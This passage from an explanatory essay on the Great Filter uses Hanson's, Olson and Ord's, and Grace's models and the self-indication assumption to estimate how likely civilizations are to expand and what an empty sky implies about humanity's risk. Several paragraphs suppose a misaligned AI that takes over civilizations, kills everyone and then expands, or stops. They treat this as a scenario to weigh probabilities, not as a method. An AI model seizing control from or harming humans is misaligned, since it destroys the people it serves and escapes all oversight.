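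The figure of 10,000 for the Milky Way is much lower than the billion in the top row of the earlier table. This is mainly because most expansions start late in Hanson and colleagues' model, so more of them fit into a partly empty universe, and because Hanson and colleagues count far fewer stars in a given volume than Kipping does. If our galaxy has had other civilizations, the two models' upper limits on *q* differ by several powers of ten, but both are far below most people's estimate for humanity.

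Hanson and colleagues conclude that anyone who finds ratios above a thousand implausible should agree with the pessimists that our galaxy has probably never had another civilization. People who hope for both a long human future and alien neighbours may not like this. Not wanting to expand would also count towards a high ratio, but Hanson and colleagues point out that many of the ways we might fail to expand involve extinction or a permanent limit on what we can do.

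### What can we infer about our own risk?

Whether an empty universe is evidence that civilizations like ours fail depends mostly on how much we know about biology.

Suppose first that we knew the rate *γ* at which human-stage civilizations arise, and that it was one per cubic billion light years per billion years. With Kipping's density of galaxies, that is one civilization for about every 290,000 galaxies each billion years. If half of them went on to expand, we would expect over 600 expansions to have begun in our past light cone, and the chance of finding our planet untouched and the sky empty would be practically zero. We could therefore be sure that *q* was tiny, which should worry us.

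Nobody knows *γ* to within a hundred powers of ten. Olson and Ord assign equal probability to each power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰. Across most of that range, human-stage civilizations are so rare that we would see nothing, whatever the value of *q*. Treated as ordinary evidence, with no special rule about observers, our untouched planet and empty sky have a probability of about 88% if half of all human-stage civilizations expand, and about 93% if only one in a million does. This evidence therefore favours the pessimistic hypothesis by a factor of 1.06.

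This is how *q* can be high in a nearly empty universe. Someone who already thought humanity had an even chance of expanding can see no sign of other civilizations, conclude that they are rare, and barely change that estimate. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* similarly argued that it would be much less surprising to learn that fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ evolves intelligent life than to learn that fewer than one civilization in 10¹⁰⁰ avoids destroying itself. So if some step must be very improbable, we should attribute most of that improbability to the origin of intelligent life.

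Some people in these discussions doubted that the filter is early because life appeared on Earth so soon after the planet became habitable. This is weak evidence under the hard-steps model, in which even a very improbable first step usually happens fairly early on any planet that completes all the steps. Others pointed to complex cells as a possible early filter, since they seem to have arisen only once, about halfway through the Earth's habitable lifetime.

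The same reasoning applies to the part of *q* that concerns AI. If misaligned AI takes over nine in ten civilizations and then expands, *q* is at least 90%, but the universe looks the same as it would if those civilizations had expanded safely under their own control. The silence therefore gives no direct evidence about whether expansionist AI would kill us, and we have to estimate that risk from what we know about AI.

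*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* is more reassuring. It argues that unless humanity is unique, something must limit civilizations before they grow by another five to seven powers of ten. That limit might be self-destruction, but not by indifferent machines that consume resources without end. The author therefore sees "no good reason to worry about conventional x-risk", though plenty to worry about the Great Filter. The argument depends on humanity not being unique. If *γ* is small enough, humanity may well be the only civilization in its past light cone, and the silence gives no reassurance about an AI that would be the first of its kind for billions of light years.

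### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

People who accept the self-indication assumption cannot so easily place the Great Filter at the origin of life. Grace (2010) pointed out in *SIA doomsday* that, under this assumption, our existence is evidence that the filter is ahead of us.

Grace compares three possible worlds, each with the filter in a different place. Suppose, for illustration, that each world has a million planets, exactly one of which produces an expanding civilization. In the first world, life never starts on the other planets. In the second, life starts easily but intelligence is rare. In the third, every planet produces a human-stage civilization, but all except one later fail. Each early-filter world has one human-stage civilization and the late-filter world has a million, so SIA favours the late filter over either early one by a million to one.

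This argument resembles the older doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of human births that probably not many more people will be born. Grace's *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why SIA, which is known for cancelling the older argument, strengthens this one.

In the original doomsday argument, the possible worlds differ only in how many people live later. The self-sampling assumption favours worlds with few later people, because we are then a larger share of the total. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the weight of each world by its total population, which cancels this effect exactly. With the Great Filter, we are also uncertain how many others are at our own stage, and both assumptions favour worlds with more of them.

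Suppose that, in the three worlds, an expanding civilization has a million times as many observers as a human-stage one, and that all of them are in the reference class. About one observer in a million is at our stage in a world with an early filter, compared with half in the world with the late filter. The self-sampling assumption therefore favours the late filter by 500,000 to one. The late-filter world also has twice as many observers overall, so SIA doubles the factor to a million instead of cancelling it.

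Grace's thesis tested three popular rules of this kind. According to the abstract, reprinted in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), two of them reliably imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, gives different results for some parameters. For instance, it would not distinguish between the three worlds if the reference class contained only human-stage civilizations.

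The argument drew objections at once. *SIA won't doom you* argued that it failed as stated because it ignored time. We know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are, and how much filtering we should infer depends on those ages. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised a different objection, later withdrawn as a misguided way of framing the problem. The point about time is a fair criticism of a three-world diagram, but it does not defeat the conclusion, since Olson and Ord later included the date in their model and still found that SIA lowers *q*.

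A more serious difficulty is that SIA also favours the idea that we live in a simulation. By one participant's rough estimate in the 2012 discussion, if there is a one-in-a-million chance that simulated people like us outnumber unsimulated ones by billions to one, SIA makes us at least a thousand times more likely to be simulated than not. Large numbers of simulations would probably need the resources of an expanding civilization, so SIA would no longer favour a universe in which nearly every civilization fails to expand. Grace's conclusion still follows if we assume that we are not simulated, but it is awkward to rely on SIA for one surprising conclusion while ignoring a stronger one.

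### What does the selection reply change?

Grace's argument and the visibility objection together imply that whatever filter lies ahead of us is probably not AI. A commenter wrote in 2012 that a late filter that AI cannot explain suggests "an unidentified risk in our future" that is much more likely than an uncontrolled AI.

The selection reply removes the premise that we would see an expanding AI, so the empty sky is no longer a reason to exclude AI as a candidate for the Great Filter. But the conclusion hardly changes, because SIA counts against expansionist AI even without astronomical evidence. A universe in which AIs take over galaxies has fewer human-stage civilizations, so SIA gives it less weight, even if every AI is invisible until it arrives.

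Suppose, for example, that *q* is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, and that misaligned AI drives half of all expansions in either case. Before applying SIA, the chance of an expansionist AI taking over from humanity is about 13%, and the chance of nothing ever expanding from Earth is about 75%. SIA gives the lower value of *q* a hundred times the weight of the higher one, which reduces the chance of an expansionist AI to 0.5% and raises the chance of no expansion to 99%.

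That is bad news for human survival, although it makes one kind of catastrophe less likely, in which an AI kills everyone and then spreads through space. It is not a reason to worry less about AI in general, because an AI that kills everyone and then stops is one of the ways to fail to expand, and SIA makes those more likely.

### What could a search tell us?

Olson and Ord turned Grace's idea into a calculation. Under SIA, we weight each combination of *γ*, *q* and *v* by the number of human-stage civilizations that arise at our date in untouched space. This number is proportional to

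*γ* × e^(−*γqv*³*s*),

where *s* is a constant that sums up the size of our past light cone and the timing of civilizations within it. Their prior for *γ* is proportional to 1/*γ*, like the one Olson used for *N*, so the *γ* in front cancels again. Adding up what remains over all values of *γ* gives

∫ e^(−*γqv*³*s*) d*γ* = 1/(*qv*³*s*).

SIA divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, just as it divides the prior probability of each speed by *v*³. Our date enters the calculation only through *s*, which cancels because it is the same for every *q* and *v*. SIA favours a *q* of one in a million over a *q* of one half by a factor of 500,000, compared with the factor of 1.06 found earlier using ordinary reasoning.

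Now suppose astronomers survey the sky, expect to recognise a share *k* of all the expansions that are in view, and find none. This multiplies the expression inside the integral by e^(−*γqk*(1 − *v*³)*s*), and the result becomes

1 / (*q* × [*v*³ + *k*(1 − *v*³)] × *s*).

The survey has changed the part in square brackets, which depends on speed, but *q* is still a separate factor outside the brackets. So finding nothing changes our estimate of speed, as before, but not our estimate of how likely civilizations are to expand. Many civilizations with a low *q* can produce as many expansions as a few with a high *q*, so we can't tell these cases apart by counting expansions. Olson and Ord show that finding one or more expansions would not change the estimate of *q* either.

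The effect on speed can be large even for an incomplete survey. Suppose that before applying SIA you thought the practical speed limit was equally likely to be 0.1c or 0.9c. This is how likely the lower limit would be after a survey that found nothing:

| Share of visible expansions the survey would recognise | Chance that the limit is 0.1c |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
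| All | 50% |

Olson and Ord do not settle what share existing observations would have detected. This matters because the selection reply needs high expansion speeds, and only a fairly thorough search can make those speeds plausible again.

Evidence about *q* would have to come from civilizations themselves. Finding the ruins of several human-stage civilizations in nearby star systems would show that *γ* is high, and because expansions are so rare, *q* would have to be low. Humanity could also provide evidence by expanding. We would do so with probability *q*, so success would multiply the probability of each possible value of *q* by that value, cancelling the earlier division and restoring our original estimate. Olson and Ord note that this news would come too late to guide us. If a misaligned AI did the expanding, nobody would be left to revise the estimate.

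The reasoning that favours a low *q* also favours a low chance of survival, not just a preference for staying at home. Olson and Ord write *q* as a product of independent chances, such as the chance of surviving until the technology exists and the chance of then choosing to expand. For each of these chances, the same calculation divides the probability of each possible value by that value. Someone who had given even odds to survival chances of 90% and 9% should now favour 9% by ten to one, whatever they think about the chance of choosing to expand. The result applies only to dangers that every human-stage civilization faces. A danger peculiar to the Earth does not affect the number of civilizations elsewhere, so SIA gives no reason to think it greater than it looks.

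The calculation also assumes that human-stage civilizations might be common. If we knew that they were too rare to fill much of the universe even if all of them expanded, SIA would not change our estimate of *q*. Suppose biologists showed that *γ* could not exceed one civilization per cubic billion light years per billion years. SIA would still greatly raise the probability that *q* is one in a thousand relative to one half, but it would barely change the relative probability of one in ten thousand and one in a million, because expansions would take up little space in either case. Progress in understanding the origin of life could therefore ease the pessimism, which no survey of distant galaxies can do.

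Olson and Ord see an earlier test in their prediction about spacecraft speeds, which relies on the same reasoning. They expect projects that aim for 0.2c to meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds began to look practical instead, the prediction of increased danger to humanity would lose its support too. Evidence that such speeds are practical would therefore weaken the case that the filter is ahead of us, even though it is also the discovery that would most strengthen the selection reply.
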